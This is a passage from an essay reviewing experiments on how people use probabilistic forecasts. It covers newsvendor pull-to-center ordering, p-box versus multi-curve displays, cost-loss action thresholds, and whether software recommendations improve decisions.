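Schweitzer and Cachon rule out several explanations. People who dislike risk would order too little of both products, and people who hate running out would order too much of both. In the second experiment, another 24 students faced demand between 901 and 1,200, so they couldn't lose money whatever they ordered. They still ordered towards the average, so a special attitude to losses can't fully explain the pattern. The remaining explanations are that players may start from average demand and adjust too little, or may dislike ordering far more or less than the actual demand. *Pull-to-center is not just for newsvendors* (2022) found the same pattern in a mathematically identical game about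 price gouging, which counts against explanations that depend on handling stock.

*A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, which covers 24 papers, finds that a group's average order reliably falls between average demand and the best order. Davis and Flicker report that earlier researchers had found the same error among professional purchasing managers. But *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered* (2014) found that individual players differed greatly, so a correction that suits the average player may make others' orders worse.

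### Practice and missing information

Players in Schweitzer and Cachon's first experiment hardly improved over the 15 rounds they played with each product. They usually repeated their last order. When they changed it, they moved towards the previous round's demand more than twice as often as away from it, although that demand did not help predict the next round's.

Much more practice does seem to help. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, Cary Deck and his co-authors let players change their order at any time while new demand figures arrived every few seconds. According to Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, the players experienced hundreds of outcomes, and their orders moved closer to the best one. A shop that orders winter coats once a year would need centuries to get that much practice, although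 its buyers could train on a simulator.

In *The newsvendor problem with unknown distribution* (2010), Benzion and colleagues had people order newspapers for 100 days and told only half of them how demand was distributed. The informed players behaved differently, but they did not necessarily order closer to the best amount or earn higher profits. Leftover papers on one day strongly affected the next day's order, even among players who knew the distribution.

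Kocabıyıkoğlu, Önkal and colleagues, in *Newsvendor decisions under incomplete information*, found instead that better information about demand consistently raised profits. The results may differ because Benzion's uninformed players had 100 days to learn roughly what demand was like. Even so, Kocabıyıkoğlu's players earned at most 84% of the profit available from the best order when margins were high, and at most 51% when they were low.

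Players who knew the demand distribution did no worse when the researchers withheld the price or the cost. Using the distribution as the theory recommends requires the critical fractile, which nobody can calculate without both figures. The result therefore suggests that players used the distribution as a rough guide to how much might sell, and that they would have gained little from a more precise one.

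### Several forecasts at once

Many people now see more than one probability for the same event. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) studied this situation in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so a person with a single forecast should send them when the chance of frost is at least 20%.

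Participants saw either a curve for every forecast or a "p-box", which shows only the outer limits of the set. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people with either display gave more weight to the worst forecast than to the best. When most curves clustered near one limit, people tended to follow the cluster and discount the outlying forecast.

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of frost at 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 40%. For someone who trusts all five equally, the chance is the average, 18.4%, which is too low to justify sending blankets. Someone who ignores the 40% forecast will be more confident in that decision. But someone with a p-box sees only that the chance is between 10% and 40%, and will send blankets if they give the worst case at least as much weight as the best.

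The p-box doesn't show how many forecasters agree, which is a flaw if the forecasters are equally reliable and largely independent. If four of the five use nearly the same model, their agreement means little, and the curves encourage readers to give it too much weight. The experiments can't establish which display is better, because decision theorists disagree about how to combine such forecasts. Green, Kabir and colleagues, who worked on a flood-forecasting problem for England's Environment Agency, also warn in *Making Decisions Using Uncertain Forecasts* (2017) that more information does not always improve decisions, especially when probabilistic forecasts conflict.

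### Matching the forecast to the task

The statistician Adrian Raftery advises forecasters to ask users about their goals before choosing what to show them. People with little at stake may need no probabilities. People who mainly want to limit a risk often need one percentile, or the probability of one bad event. He thinks only some users can state their losses and work through the full decision calculation.

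The experiments mostly support this advice. The flood players needed only the chance that the river would pass 3.9 m, and bus passengers did nearly as well with a single well-chosen quantile as with the best displays. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* likewise reports that people without expertise can use uncertainty information when its format suits the task and how they think.

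But giving people the right number may not be enough. Players in the salting game had the chance of frost, which was exactly what they needed, but most of them applied too high a threshold to it. The right number also depends on the task. A 0.8 quantile suits the wetsuit seller O'Neill at its present prices, and a passenger going to a job interview needs a safer bus time than one going to brunch. A forecaster can show one number first and keep the whole distribution available for anyone whose task changes.

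### Too few options

Some decision makers say they don't need finer probabilities. LeClerc's thesis opens by quoting Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that 61 models of a storm's track didn't help his organisation. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said.

People who have tried to introduce forecasting into government report that senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about, and that an aide may remove a percentage from a minister's briefing because it looks too technical. On this view, officials mainly need help framing the question and finding things they could do about it, and numbers are useful largely because they reveal disagreement. For example, two colleagues who both call an event "likely" may discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

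The levee town example supports this complaint. The ice-jam forecast gives a 10% chance of flooding, and sandbagging, which costs $2 million, is worthwhile at any chance above 2%. If a forecaster refines the 10% to 8%, the town still sandbags and saves nothing. If an engineer points out that a crew could safely remove the danger by breaking up the ice for $500,000, the town saves $1.5 million.

But this is an argument for adding options, and the town still needs a probability to compare them. If the chance of a flood were only 0.13%, as under the normal forecast, even the cheaper option would cost more than it saved. The complaint also rests mainly on professional experience, not on experiments that compare giving people better options with giving them better probabilities.

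### Letting software decide

Supporters of whole distributions can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that software can combine a distribution with the user's costs and recommend an action, so nobody has to read the distribution. Schweitzer and Cachon cite a 1996 study by Marshall Fisher and Ananth Raman, whose ordering algorithm raised a fashion manufacturer's profits by about 60% compared with its managers' unaided decisions. Zalando's system works similarly, although its estimated gains assume that merchants follow every recommendation.

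The salting game tested that assumption. Always following the software's advice would have given a player the lowest possible expected cost, but players who saw the advice did no better overall than players who saw only the temperature. LeClerc suspected that they didn't understand where the advice came from, and ran a second experiment with 169 students. Some read the calculation behind the 17% rule, and others read why the advice pays off in the long run. Students who read either explanation had average costs of about $1,075 a night, compared with $1,082 for those who got the advice without an explanation and $1,094 for those who got no advice. These differences could have been due to chance, but players with the plain advice or the calculation made fewer mistakes on nights near the threshold.

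Good advice can look bad in this game. When the chance of frost is 20%, the software correctly recommends salting, but the salt is unnecessary four times out of five.

Showing the chance of frost behind each recommendation worked better. In a third experiment, with 178 students, players who saw both the advice and the percentage chance of frost paid an average of $1,034 a night, compared with $1,121 for players who saw only the temperature. No group saw the probabilities without the advice, so the experiment can't show how much the advice added. Even the best group paid more than the $1,000 a night it would have cost to salt every night.

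A recommendation can also leave out information the reader needs. The software gives the same message for an 18% chance of frost as for a 90% chance, so a manager who has salt for only two of the next five nights can't tell which nights need it most.

Someone also has to give the software the costs. The game's designers set them, but the online grocer with the 97% service target couldn't say what a disappointed customer cost. *High-resolution impact-based early warning system for riverine flooding* notes that emergency managers often have to choose their own risk thresholds where agencies have not set official ones.

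Any probability threshold for acting implies a ratio between the cost of acting and the damage it prevents, even if nobody has calculated it. *Seasonal forecasting of dissolved organic carbon in a Mediterranean catchment* describes a monthly report for a water company that converts the chance of unusually high organic carbon, which can form unwanted by-products during disinfection, into four levels of action. The lowest level, "watch", covers chances below 60%, and the company moves to "act" at 70%. By the cost–loss rule, 70% is the right threshold only if acting costs 70% of the damage it prevents. If acting cost 20% of the damage, the company should act at 20%, a chance that the report would still label "watch". The high threshold may partly reflect doubts about the forecasts, but the company can't judge whether it is sensible without estimating what a bad month would cost.
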